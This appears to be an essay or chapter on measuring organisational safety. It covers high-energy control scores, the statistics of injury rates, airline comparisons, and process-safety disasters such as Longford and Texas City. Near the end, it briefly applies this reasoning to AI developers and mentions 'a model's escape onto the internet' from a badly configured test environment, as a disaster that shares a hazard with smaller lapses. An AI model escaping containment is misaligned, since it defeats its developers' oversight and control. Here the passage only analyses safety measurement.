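A company can send an observer to check whether its workers are protected from the things that could kill them, instead of counting past injuries. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes a standard way to do this. The observer watches a crew at work and lists every hazard with more than 1,500 joules of energy, roughly that of a 50-kilogram load falling 3 metres. Above that level, death or serious injury is the most likely result if the hazard strikes a person.

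The observer then checks whether each of these hazards has a "direct control". To qualify, a safeguard must target that hazard, bring the energy below 1,500 joules when workers install and use it properly, and still work if somebody makes a mistake. A well-anchored fall-arrest system can qualify, but training and warning signs can't. The score is the percentage of high-energy hazards with a direct control.

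In one example, a crew using a crane to lower a shelter over a pipe faced nine high-energy hazards. The nearby power line was switched off and the gas cylinders were in good order, but nothing separated the workers from the hanging load or from passing vehicles. Five of the nine hazards had a direct control, for a score of 56 per cent.

In 2023 nobody had tested whether the score predicted injuries. *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attempt, with 31 utility and construction companies in the United States and Canada. Over three months in 2024, trained assessors carried out 560 high-energy control assessments. They also used a 15-point checklist to score 439 safety briefings that crews held before starting work. The companies supplied injury records for the 18 months before the assessments and the four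 months after.

Past injury rates predicted both scores. Each additional recordable injury per 200,000 hours was associated with a control score about 3.8 percentage points lower (interval 0.6 to 6.9) and a briefing score about 3.6 points lower (0.2 to 7.0). This supports a modest version of the comparison claim, because companies with more everyday injuries also tended to leave more of their deadly hazards uncontrolled. The result is a little surprising from Hallowell, who had earlier argued that recordable injuries are almost entirely random. But the association is loose. Control scores ranged from 17 to 92 per cent, so a difference of one injury per 200,000 hours is a poor guide to any particular company's score. The samples were also small, with 23 companies for the control scores and 19 for the briefings.

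The control score in turn predicted serious injuries, defined as deaths, near-deaths and permanent injuries. After allowing for hours worked, companies had about 3 per cent fewer serious injuries in the next four months for each additional percentage point on the score. The uncertainty interval for that estimate runs from almost no reduction to about 6 per cent. At the central estimate, a company 10 points ahead of another would be expected to have about a quarter fewer serious injuries.

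This result is fragile. The companies had 106 serious injuries over the full 22 months, and at an even rate only about 19 of those would have fallen in the final four. The same analysis also produced less plausible results. Companies had about 7 per cent more serious injuries for each extra point on their briefing score, and those with better control scores had more injuries that led to restricted work or a change of job. Bayona and colleagues suggest that companies with formal briefings may report serious injuries more consistently. That may be right, but differences in reporting could then have produced favourable results too. Bayona and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say what causes what.

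The researchers also did not test whether the control score predicts serious injuries better than past injury rates do. They compared past injury rates with briefings and control scores, and then those scores with later injuries. A direct test would include both past injury rates and control scores in one model of later serious injuries, and it would need far more than 19 such injuries. The mining results can't substitute for this test, because one more injury at a mine and one more percentage point of control are not comparable units.

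Companies are adopting the assessments anyway. In a survey of 72 companies, 26 per cent used them, up from 20 per cent a year earlier (Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues, 2025, *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report*). Hallowell has a commercial interest in the method. He is chief executive of Safety Function, according to the software firm Intelex. City AM's *Intelex Partners with Safety Function* announced that the two firms had launched an app for carrying out the assessments.

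## Chance and exposure when organisations are compared

Yorio and Moore had data on hundreds of deaths at more than 27,000 mines. Most comparisons cover only a few organisations and a handful of events. With numbers that small, the safer organisation can easily have the worse record by chance.

### How rare events scatter

Suppose a company averages one injury a year and nothing about it ever changes. It still won't have exactly one injury every year. If each hour of work carries the same tiny risk, and one injury makes the next neither more nor less likely, the yearly counts follow the Poisson distribution. When the average is λ, the probability of exactly N events is

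λ^N × e^(−λ) / N!

where e is about 2.718 and N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. With an average of one, the company has a 37 per cent chance of no injuries in a year, a 37 per cent chance of one, and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. So about one year in four, injuries will be at least double the average even though nobody has become more careless.

Chance matters less as counts grow. The standard deviation of a Poisson distribution, a measure of its typical scatter, is the square root of the average. A company that averages 4 injuries a year will usually have between 2 and 6, which is within 50 per cent of its average. A company that averages 100 will usually have between 90 and 110, which is within 10 per cent.

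One collapsed scaffold can injure several people at once, which breaks the Poisson assumption that injuries occur independently. Such clusters make injury counts vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts, so Poisson calculations tend to understate how different two equally safe companies can look.

### Seven injuries against twenty-four

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to the recordable injury rate (TRIR), the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. In one of the paper's invented examples, Company B has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours and Company C has 24 in 6 million. The rates are 1.4 and 0.8, so a client might conclude that C is nearly twice as safe.

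B worked 14 per cent of the two companies' combined hours. If their true rates are equal, each of the 31 injuries had a 14 per cent chance of happening at B, so B would have about 4.4 of them on average. The probability that B would have at least the 7 injuries it had by chance alone is about 0.13, or about one in eight.

The record is still weak evidence against B. It is about 2.3 times as probable if B's true rate is 1.8 times C's than if the two rates are equal, and no other assumption about the rates gives a higher likelihood ratio. A client who already had reason to worry about B should worry slightly more.

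Hallowell and colleagues used confidence intervals instead. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate 95 per cent of the time. B's interval runs from 0.69 to 2.95 and C's from 0.54 to 1.19. The two intervals overlap, but C's starts below B's, so the researchers are mistaken in saying that C's fits within B's. They conclude from this that the two records are indistinguishable.

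Overlap between intervals is also a poor test of whether two rates differ. If both companies kept the same rates for three years, B would have 21 injuries and C would have 72. Their intervals would still overlap slightly (0.93 to 2.18 for B and 0.64 to 1.01 for C), but the probability of B doing at least this badly by chance would be only about 0.02.

Hallowell and colleagues also wrongly use an interval to predict next year's result. The interval expresses uncertainty about a company's true injury rate. For a company with one injury in 200,000 hours, it is 0.18 to 5.66, and they treat a future rate below 0.18 as unusually low. Yet their own chart gives a company with a true rate of 1 a 37 per cent chance of having no injuries.

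Their practical advice still holds despite these mistakes. A new company that has an injury in its first 1,000 hours has a rate of 200, but the interval around it is 35 to 1,128. Estimating a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 takes about 300 million hours, or a year's work for 150,000 people. Yet companies often report their rates to one or two decimal places.

### Are injury rates almost entirely random?

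Hallowell and colleagues also analysed 15 years of real monthly records of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies. They fitted a model to each company's past rates and tested how well it predicted later ones. They concluded that the rates were 96 to 98 per cent random, that reasonable predictions needed at least 100 months of data, and that injury rates were not associated with deaths.

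The 96 to 98 per cent figure is compatible with appreciable differences in safety between companies, because chance accounts for less of the variation as the record gets longer. Suppose that contractors average two injuries a month, and that their true averages typically differ from this by 0.3 either way (the standard deviation). The variance, which measures variation, is the square of the standard deviation. In one month's counts, chance contributes a variance of 2 and the real differences contribute 0.09, so chance accounts for about 96 per cent of the variation. Over five years the average count is 120. Chance then contributes 120 and the real differences contribute 324, so chance accounts for 27 per cent, even though the contractors' true monthly averages differ by as much as before.

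This fits the finding that prediction requires at least 100 months of data. It also means the 96 to 98 per cent figure applies to monthly rates at companies of a certain size, and would be lower for longer periods or larger workforces.

### Three trillion hours

Hallowell and colleagues report that their data cover 3.26 trillion hours of work, which can't be right. At 2,000 hours per person per year, ten companies would together have needed about 109 million full-time workers for 15 years, more than half of the American workforce.

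"Trillion" is probably a slip for "billion". The *2022 CII Safety Summary Report*, from the Construction Industry Institute (CII), covers 51 organisations that build or commission large projects. They reported 1.02 billion hours of work for 2021, or about 20 million each. At that rate, ten organisations would work about 3 billion hours in 15 years. The average was higher in 2024, when 61 organisations reported 1.9 billion hours to CII, but even at that rate the total would be only about 4.7 billion.

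The same figure appears in the original report, which Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) published under the same title. That report gives the period as 17 years in one place and 15 in another. Peer reviewers did not catch the error. The trade magazine ENR raised the total to 3.6 trillion in *New Construction Safety Alliance Questions Accepted Wisdom*. No correction seems to have appeared.

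The slip matters because it changes how many deaths the researchers could have studied. CII's members reported five deaths in 2021. At their death rate that year, 3.26 trillion hours of work would include about 16,000 deaths, enough to detect even a faint association with injury rates. But 3.26 billion hours would include only about 16, or about 150 at the rate for construction as a whole, which is roughly nine times higher.

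Suppose there were 16 deaths, and the five companies with the most injuries had twice the death rate of the other five. If both groups worked the same hours, about 11 of the deaths would happen in the more dangerous group on average. But a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would happen 21 per cent of the time even if the groups were equally safe. Statistical significance usually requires a result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, which here means at least 13 deaths in one group. A real doubling of the risk would produce such a result only about 17 per cent of the time, so researchers would usually miss it. With 150 deaths, they would almost certainly detect a doubling but would usually miss a 20 per cent increase.

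Finding no association in such data is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Hallowell and colleagues infer that injuries and deaths "occur for different reasons". That may be true, but finding no correlation among so few deaths can't establish it. The American mining studies had far more deaths and found small associations.

### Cooper's reply

Cooper, in *Take with a large pinch of salt*, examined the broader claim that injury rates do not predict deaths, and found evidence on both sides. In support of the claim, he cites a 2003 Australian mining study in which deaths persisted while lost-time injuries declined, and a committee of oil and gas producers that concluded in 2005 that injury rates had little value for predicting deaths or major accidents. Against it, he cites the American mining studies, which he considers strong evidence that past injuries can predict deaths. He concludes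 that the question is still unsettled.

Cooper points out that companies can manipulate injury rates by recording medical treatment, which counts, as first aid, which does not. Small firms also tend to have higher rates than large ones, so comparing a small contractor with a large one may mislead clients. He would not use the rates to set managers' bonuses or to blame safety staff.

But Cooper also argues that an unreliable measure must be invalid, which is too strong if "invalid" means useless for prediction. A noisy measure may be almost useless for judging one company and still help predict deaths across thousands of sites, as one did in the mines. Bayona and colleagues, who include Hallowell, now recommend combining injury rates with direct checks on hazards.

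### Ranking airlines

Airlines can be compared by their fatal crashes, which are too public to hide. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, published by the Flight Safety Foundation in 2000, measures the probability that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. This probability is the sum of the fractions of passengers killed on each flight, divided by the number of flights. A crash that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2 to the sum.

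Between 1987 and 1996, America's large, long-established airlines had 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million flights. These were equivalent to 6.63 full losses, or a risk of about 1 in 6.5 million per flight. USAir had 19 per cent of the flights but 53 per cent of the losses, so its risk per flight was about five times that of the other airlines combined.

Barnett and Wang calculated that even if all the airlines were equally safe, there would be an 11 per cent chance that the unluckiest one would have a share of the losses as large as USAir's. They considered whichever airline came out worst, not USAir in particular, because some airline always comes last. In the same way, if 100 people each toss a fair coin 20 times, about two of them will get 15 or more heads, and someone who looked only at those two might wrongly suspect their coins.

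USAir's record in other years also suggests bad luck. In the previous decade its risk had been about a fifth of the other airlines'. From 1997 to February 2000 it had no passenger deaths. American Airlines had a fatal accident in that period, after a perfect domestic record in 1987–96.

The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), includes rankings of eight airlines over three overlapping decades. Although each decade shared five years with the next, a different airline came first each time, and each of those airlines was in the bottom half in the other two decades. The study concluded that accident records could not support a ranking of individual American airlines.

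The FAA study compares crashes to rolls of a die. It puts the chance that a fair die will show the same number at least four times in six rolls at around 10 per cent, but the correct figure is about 5 per cent. If six equally large airlines had six crashes between them and one airline had four, that would be a borderline case, and a regulator would have some reason to look more closely.

Barnett and Czerwinski reminded the FAA in *Airline Health and Safety* that a difference that could be due to chance may still be real. Crashes are so rare that even a very uneven split between airlines is unlikely to be statistically significant. Czerwinski and Barnett (2006) therefore used a stronger test in *Airlines as Baseball Players*, comparing how often airlines had life-threatening events and then how well they recovered from emergencies. They found that the long-established airlines were about equally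 good at keeping passengers alive on American domestic jet flights from 1983 to 2002. This is better evidence of equal safety than the crash counts alone.

Larger differences appear between groups of airlines. Barnett and Wang estimated the risk at 1 in 500,000 on domestic jet flights in developing countries, compared with 1 in 8 million in rich ones. But on routes between the two groups of countries, airlines from both had a risk of about 1 in 600,000. Much of the gap may therefore come from where the planes fly rather than who operates them. Someone who compared only the airlines' overall records could easily blame the operators for dangerous flying conditions.

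### Do an airline's smaller incidents predict deaths?

Barnett and Wang also checked whether major American airlines with more non-fatal events per flight had a higher risk of passenger deaths between January 1990 and March 1996. They used correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1 and would be positive if airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have a higher death risk.

| Non-fatal events | Correlation with passenger death risk |
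|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, and the more serious the events, the more negative the correlation. Barnett and Wang concluded that non-fatal events do not help measure an airline's current safety, although safety professionals should still learn from them. They add that between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at major American airlines while the risk of death fell by two-thirds.

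The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because there were only about ten major American airlines to compare. With a sample that small, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 or below about −0.63 to be statistically significant. The incident correlation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to nearly 0.6. The FAA study, which reproduces the same four numbers, warns readers not to take them literally.

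Barnett and Wang found no significant evidence that these airlines differed in safety. If the differences in their death records were mostly luck, no measure could have predicted them. The correlations are therefore a reason not to choose between major American airlines by counting incidents, but incidents might still reveal a dangerous airline in an industry where safety varies more.

The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* describes two other tests. A 1988 study found no relationship between airlines' incident rates and their accident rates. It found that smaller airlines with more accidents also had more enforcement actions against them, but could not establish which led to which. In 1990 the FAA found that near mid-air collisions were more common at busy airports but were not significantly related to actual mid-air collisions. This test compares near misses with accidents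 of the same type, as Heinrich's defenders would want, but mid-air collisions are so rare that the FAA could easily have missed a real relationship.

### What did predict airline accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, had more success using airlines' finances to predict accidents. She studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 using a Poisson model, in which an airline's expected number of accidents is its number of flights multiplied by an accident rate. The rate could vary with the airline's profits in the previous year, the length of its flights, its experience and its operating conditions. She included non-fatal accidents because the average airline had a fatal accident only about once in six years, compared with 1.35 accidents of any kind a year.

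A rise of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating margin (profit as a share of revenue, before interest and tax) was associated with about 7 per cent fewer accidents the next year. An airline with 3.42 accidents per million flights would fall to 3.17.

This basic estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, but the association became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. That comparison makes it unlikely that the association arises because some airlines have managers who are good at both profits and safety. It also distinguishes bad years from bad airlines, which the mining studies could not do. A poor financial year was a small warning of more accidents at the same airline.

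The association was strongest among small airlines, where a fall of 10 percentage points in the margin went with roughly 23 to 32 per cent more accidents. Rose found no clear effect for the largest airlines. She suggests that regulators may constrain large airlines more tightly, or that large airlines may find it easier to raise money for safety.

Rose then examined incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents. At large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. So financial pressure may raise both incidents and accidents at small airlines, as the common-cause hypothesis predicts. But Rose did not test whether incidents predicted accidents. She also trusted the incident data less, partly because careful airlines may report a larger share of their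 incidents.

Later research suggests that lower profits do not always mean more accidents. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its financial target. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 per cent for every 10 per cent that results deviated from the target in either direction, which implies that an airline far below its target would be safer than one just short of it. Madsen suggests that people take more risks when a goal is within reach. He warned passengers not to use his findings to choose an airline.

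### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs a count of events, a measure of exposure and a consistent definition of an event. Chance could explain less of the difference between organisations when the counts are larger. It could explain much of the difference between seven injuries and 24, but almost none of the difference between 700 and 2,400 in a hundred times the hours.

Exposure should be measured by the activity that creates most of the risk. According to the *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, around 70 per cent of accidents that destroy an airliner happen during take-off, initial climb, final approach or landing, which take up about 6 per cent of flight time. Most researchers therefore count flights instead of hours or miles. Suppose two airlines each have one accident per million flights, but one makes one-hour trips and the other five-hour trips. A rate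 per hour in the air would make the short-haul airline look five times as dangerous.

Even with the right unit of exposure, the risk per unit can differ between organisations. Rose found that Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere, probably because of harsh weather and difficult operating conditions. An Alaskan airline should therefore be compared with others that fly in similar conditions when judging whether it is careless.

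Definitions matter because the same word can cover very different events. The accidents in Madsen's study ranged from fatal crashes to a plane hit by a baggage cart. An airline with ten baggage-cart collisions may well be safer than an airline with one fatal crash.

The same requirements apply to AI developers. Suppose one developer has nine known leaks in a year and another has three. If they are equally careful and make the same number of releases, chance alone will produce a split at least this uneven about 15 per cent of the time. The two totals also measure different things if the nine leaks include misdirected emails and the three are all published source code.

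## When everyday accidents and disasters have different causes

Even an accurate count of small accidents doesn't help predict disasters if the two have unrelated causes. Because of this possibility, industries that handle dangerous substances divide safety into personal safety, which protects workers from everyday injuries such as falls and cuts, and process safety, which prevents fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants.

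Clay, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Safety & Process Safety*, illustrate the difference with three incidents from the files of Britain's workplace safety regulator:

- At a chemical factory, a worker apparently fell from a roof, landed on pipework and fractured a rib. The same fall could have happened in any industry.
- At a whisky distillery, a glass window in a pipe broke and about 2,000 litres of strong alcohol escaped near electric lights. A walled basin caught the liquid, the lights were of a type designed not to ignite vapour, and nobody got hurt.
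- At a third site, pumps and seals failed and chlorine flowed backwards through the water pipes. Two workers went to investigate the alarm without breathing equipment, and both needed time off work. Several earlier hazard studies had missed this route for the gas.

An injury rate would include one injury from the fall, two from the chlorine leak, and none from the alcohol. But someone trying to prevent an explosion or a toxic cloud would learn much more from the alcohol and the chlorine than from the fall.

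### How a company can do well at one and badly at the other

Handrails, gloves and tidy floors prevent everyday injuries. Preventing an explosion takes relief valves, alarms, inspections of ageing metal, and engineers who have worked out what happens if a pump stops. A company can improve the first set of safeguards for years without improving the second.

A company also has more incentive to reduce everyday injuries than to prevent disasters. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008) point out in *Linking OII and RMP data* that reducing injuries soon lowers compensation costs, while the savings from avoiding an explosion are less tangible and further off. A manager who postpones inspecting a relief valve will usually see no change in the plant's results, perhaps for decades.

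Injuries also tend to happen where people are, which may not be where the dangerous equipment is. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, cites unpublished work by the safety researcher Andrew Hale on a Dutch chemical plant, where almost all of the injuries that led to lost working time happened during activities such as walking around the site and using the stairs. A gas compressor station that normally runs unattended may have no injuries and still endanger people nearby.

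### Three disasters that followed good injury records

On 25 September 1998 an explosion at a gas plant in Longford, near Melbourne, killed two workers and injured eight. It cut off gas to the state of Victoria for two weeks. According to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, the outage affected about 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses. The plant belonged to Esso, a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon.

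In *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, the sociologist Hopkins (2003) argues that Esso's success in cutting its rate of lost-time injuries "effectively to zero" contributed to the explosion. Esso measured safety by this rate, and when staff decided which repairs were urgent for safety, they considered whether a broken part might make somebody slip, trip or fall. A vital valve therefore stayed broken for two weeks, and operators had to work a bypass valve by hand.

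The operators made a mistake with the bypass, and liquid spilled into other parts of the plant and eventually stopped the pumps that circulated warm oil. Without the oil, a metal heat exchanger became so cold that it turned brittle. When the operators restarted the flow of warm oil, the metal cracked and the escaping gas caught fire.

A month earlier the plant had also lost its flow of warm oil, and ice had formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch. Nobody entered this in the incident reporting system, which staff used for events that had caused or could have caused lost-time injuries. Hopkins believes that an investigation would have led to new procedures and training, and that trained operators would not have restarted the oil, though he acknowledges that this is speculative. Still, the earlier event is a far better candidate for a warning than even a large number of minor injuries,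 because it began the same way as the disaster and could have ended like it.

Hopkins identifies other causes besides the injury figures. To save money, Esso had moved its engineers away from the site in 1992 and indefinitely postponed a hazard study of the plant that exploded. The Royal Commission that investigated the explosion put most weight on the operators' lack of training.

BP's refinery in Texas City exploded on 23 March 2005, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review. BP formed and funded the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker.

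The panel credited BP with significantly improving its personal injury rates before the explosion. In a statement reported by CBS News, it concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" those improvements as a sign that process safety at its American refineries was acceptable. The panel found "material deficiencies" at all five refineries, although only one had exploded in 2005. Even if BP had recognized that its process safety was poor, it could not have told from that which refinery would have the disaster, or when.

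In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. Six months later, Krause listed it with Texas City and two other disasters, and wrote that in virtually every case the rate of recordable injuries in the preceding years had been "low, very low, or improving". He gave no figures, so his claim is weaker evidence than the detailed accounts of Longford and Texas City.

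### What the disasters can't show

These cases show that a good injury record does not guarantee process safety. But people retell them because the good records make the disasters surprising, so the cases don't show that an injury record is useless as a predictor.

Suppose an industry has 900 plants with good injury records and 100 with bad ones. Over ten years, nine of the plants with good records and four of those with bad records have a disaster. The plants with bad records were four times as likely to have a disaster (4 per cent against 1 per cent). But most of the disasters happened at plants with good records, because there were more of those plants, so a book about those nine disasters could mislead readers into thinking that injury records don't predict disasters.

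Researchers testing whether injury records predict disasters also have to count the plants that had no disaster. Elliott and colleagues did this for the American chemical industry. One of them, Isadore Rosenthal, also sat on the Baker Panel.

### 1,086 chemical plants

American plants that store more than a threshold amount of any of 140 toxic or flammable substances must report their accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) surveys workplace injuries. The two agencies' records had no common identification number for plants, so Elliott and colleagues matched them by name and address. They found 1,086 plants with both kinds of record for 1996 to 2000, including refrigerated warehouses, poultry processors, plastics factories and oil refineries.

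The study looked at two kinds of chemical accident. The first was any accident that injured somebody. The second, called a severe accident here, killed somebody, forced people to evacuate or shelter indoors, harmed the environment, or caused at least $100,000 of damage.

| Chemical accident at the plant | Plants with one | Their injury rate | Injury rate at other plants | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
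| Severe accident | 53 | 2.62 | 3.46 | 0.039 |
| Accident with an injury | 95 | 3.36 | 3.42 | 0.057 |

The injury rates are annual work injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, roughly the same scale as TRIR. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups of plants were really the same.

Plants that had a severe accident had injury rates 24 per cent lower than plants without one. Taken at face value, this would mean plants that were safer for their workers were more likely to have a severe accident.

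But the two groups did different work. Poultry processing injures many people but involves relatively few dangerous chemicals, while oil refining and petrochemicals have low injury rates but enormous stocks of flammable and toxic material. Comparing them is like comparing the packing plant and the roofing firm in the earlier example. The kind of work done at a refinery accounts for both its low injury rate and its danger, so the low rate isn't what causes explosions. Statisticians call this confounding.

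To correct for this, Elliott and colleagues gave each plant a hazard score. For each chemical, they divided the largest amount on site by the reporting threshold and took the base-2 logarithm, which gives the number of doublings above the threshold. They then added the results. A plant with four times the threshold amount of chlorine and twice the threshold amount of ammonia would score 2 + 1 = 3. More dangerous chemicals have lower thresholds, so the same weight adds more to the score. Plants with higher injury rates tended to have lower hazard scores (rank correlation −0.44).

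Once the researchers compared plants with similar scores, neither kind of accident had a statistically significant association with injury rates (p = 0.14 for accidents with injuries and p = 0.091 for severe accidents). The model allowed the risk to rise and fall in any smooth pattern as injury rates increased, and Elliott and colleagues saw no consistent trend in severe accidents, so the second result was not close to showing that injuries predict disasters.

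Plants with more than ten injuries a year per 100 workers, about three times the average, seemed to have a higher risk of accidents with injuries. A similar pattern appeared when the researchers looked separately at food manufacturers (p = 0.13) and chemical manufacturers (p = 0.46), but it was too uncertain to conclude much from.

The study could easily have missed a real relationship. Suppose researchers split the plants into two equal groups by number of injuries, and the group with more injuries had twice the risk of a severe accident. With only 53 such accidents, they would find a statistically significant difference about 60 per cent of the time. If the risk were 50 per cent higher instead, that would happen less than a quarter of the time. The results are good evidence against a very strong link between everyday injuries and chemical disasters, but not against a modest one.

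Elliott and colleagues also compared injuries and accidents from the same five years, so some of the injuries came after the accidents. Their study tests whether plants with more injuries also have more accidents, but it can't show whether a rise in injuries at a plant predicts an accident there.

### Sufficient or merely necessary?

Elliott and colleagues distinguished two ways everyday safety might matter. They called it *sufficient* if plants with low injury rates have a lower than average risk of major accidents. They called it *necessary but not sufficient* if plants with high injury rates have a higher than average risk, but a low rate does not indicate a lower than average risk. They found no support for everyday safety being sufficient and limited support for its being necessary.

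These meanings are looser than the ordinary ones. If good everyday safety were strictly necessary for avoiding major accidents, every plant with a bad injury record would have a major accident, and most don't.

The two hypotheses differ when the extra risk is concentrated in a few very bad plants, even though some plants can be above average only if others are below it. Suppose that among 1,000 plants, 50 have terrible injury rates and a 10 per cent chance of a major accident, while the other 950 all have a 5 per cent chance, whether they have an ordinary number of injuries or hardly any. Learning that a plant has a terrible injury rate would raise the estimate of its risk from the average of 5.25 per cent to 10 per cent, but learning that it doesn't would lower the estimate only to 5 per cent.

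That pattern would explain how Esso and BP could have good injury records before their disasters and a terrible record could still be a reason for concern. But the evidence for it is the hint at the highest injury rates, which could easily be chance.

### Do near misses and accidents have the same causes?

Researchers can test the common-cause hypothesis more directly by comparing the causes of minor and major accidents in investigation reports. Wright did this with 240 incidents at one British railway company. Seventeen had killed or injured somebody, 25 had caused damage and 198 were near misses. She assigned 750 causes in all, classified into 21 types such as lapses of attention, broken rules, fatigue and poor equipment design.

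She then compared how large a share of the causes each type accounted for at each level of severity. Only three types differed significantly:

- Inadequate training accounted for 7.7 per cent of the causes of deaths and injuries, but only 0.7 per cent of the causes of near misses.
- Problems with procedures accounted for 16.6 and 6.9 per cent.
- "Knowledge-based" errors, such as misjudging an unfamiliar situation, accounted for 10.2 and 2.3 per cent.

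Wright concluded that this gave qualified support to the common-cause hypothesis, and published the comparison with van der Schaaf as *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (2005). Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf reported in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (2007) that accidents and near misses in which Dutch trains had passed signals at danger also shared the same patterns of causes.

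The British differences may not be real. Managers investigated the serious accidents, often in great depth, while most information on near misses came from voluntary, confidential reports by train drivers. Wright suspects that managers look for failures of training and procedure because they know how to fix them. Drivers may also not realise that they misunderstood a situation.

But her method could also have hidden real differences. Anyone who compares many types of cause will find some differences by chance, so Wright required stronger evidence than usual for each one. This precaution makes sense when a researcher hopes to find differences, but Wright's hypothesis was that there are none, so the stricter standard made it easier to confirm. When she grouped the causes into four broad categories, two would have differed significantly by the usual standard, though only just. Seventeen serious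 accidents are also too few to reveal anything but large differences.

The seven-company study described earlier, *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the causes of 55 incidents that had killed or seriously injured someone, or realistically could have, with those of 35 that could not have. Failures of basic life-saving rules, such as those for working at height or isolating machinery, explained 42 per cent of the dangerous incidents and none of the others. Human factors unrelated to those rules explained 11 per cent of the dangerous incidents and 74 per cent of the others.

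Some of this difference comes from the method. The researchers first judged whether an incident could have killed someone, and they would naturally say yes to a fall from height or contact with live machinery. They then found that potentially fatal incidents were associated with heights and machinery. The comparison is still useful to a company deciding which incidents to investigate, but it's weaker evidence of different causes than it appears from the percentages. The researchers also deliberately left out explosions and other process accidents that killed several people, so their results are not direct evidence about disasters like Texas City.

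### Accidents that move in opposite directions

Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, studied Finnish industry from 1977 to 1991. In construction, the fatal accident rate tended to be high when the non-fatal rate was low, a statistically significant relationship. The death rate also rose when the volume of building work fell. Saloniemi and Oksanen took this as evidence that fatal and non-fatal accidents have different causes.

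Wright objects that Saloniemi and Oksanen had no information on the causes of any accident, and that nobody can infer causes from counts. She is right that counts can't identify causes, but if the same causes produced fatal and non-fatal accidents in steady proportions, the two rates should have risen and fallen together. The Finnish figures are therefore evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. The strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the non-fatal figures. Saloniemi and Oksanen warn that social circumstances affect which non-fatal accidents get into the statistics. If builders were reluctant to report injuries when jobs were scarce, for example, recorded injuries would fall without any improvement in safety.

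In 1993, Tinline and another researcher named Wright compared leaks of dangerous substances with lost-time injuries at chemical plants. They found little or no correlation, either between companies or within them. Linda Wright dismisses this study for the same reason as the Finnish one. But testing a prediction requires counts, so the study is still direct evidence against using injuries to forecast leaks. The result within companies weighs against the warning claim as well as the comparison claim.

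The railway and chemical results are compatible because the two studies compared different kinds of events. Wright compared train drivers' accidents with their near misses, and both mostly involved the same trains, signals and rules. Tinline and his colleague compared leaks with injuries that may have had nothing to do with the chemicals.

### When prediction is plausible

Hale suggests replacing the single injury triangle with a separate one for each kind of event. In one triangle, a large leak would sit above smaller leaks, and in another, a fall would sit above stumbles and caught falls. Bellamy (2015) similarly concluded that studying ordinary work accidents can help prevent major ones if both involve the same type of hazard, which contradicts the view that personal and process safety are entirely unrelated. Winge and Albrechtsen (2018) found that the mix of construction accident types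 changed with severity, and attributed this to differences in the work, the hazard, and the type and amount of energy involved. Heinrich's defenders say he meant something like this by "similar" accidents.

As a working rule, small events can plausibly help predict a disaster when they involve the same hazard and the same safeguards. The frozen pipes at Longford meet both conditions, while a sprained ankle in the plant's car park meets neither.

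A small accident can involve the same hazard as a disaster without helping to predict it. Suppose a chemist spills a beaker of solvent in a refinery's laboratory. The solvent could burn, like the contents of the storage tanks outside, but level sensors and automatic shut-offs keep the tanks from overflowing. No one could tell from a hundred spilled beakers whether the sensors and shut-offs work.

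Sometimes one safeguard protects against several hazards. Many plants require a written permit before maintenance to ensure that somebody has shut off the power and drained the pipes. If workers routinely start before the permit is ready, one may cut a hand in a machine and another may open a pipe full of gas. The cut hand would then be relevant to process safety, although it looks like an ordinary injury. Clay and colleagues saw a possible link of this kind even in the fall from the roof, because the worker had apparently gone somewhere the job plan didn't require.

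The same reasoning applies to AI developers. A badly configured test environment shares both a hazard and a safeguard with a model's escape onto the internet, while a misdirected press release usually shares neither.

The rule identifies promising predictors, but it doesn't establish that they work. The railway researchers showed that near misses and accidents have mostly similar causes, but they didn't show that a rise in near misses comes before an accident. Even a whole national industry may have too few deaths from any one cause to test whether it does, as Moore and colleagues found in mining.

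### The case for a common culture

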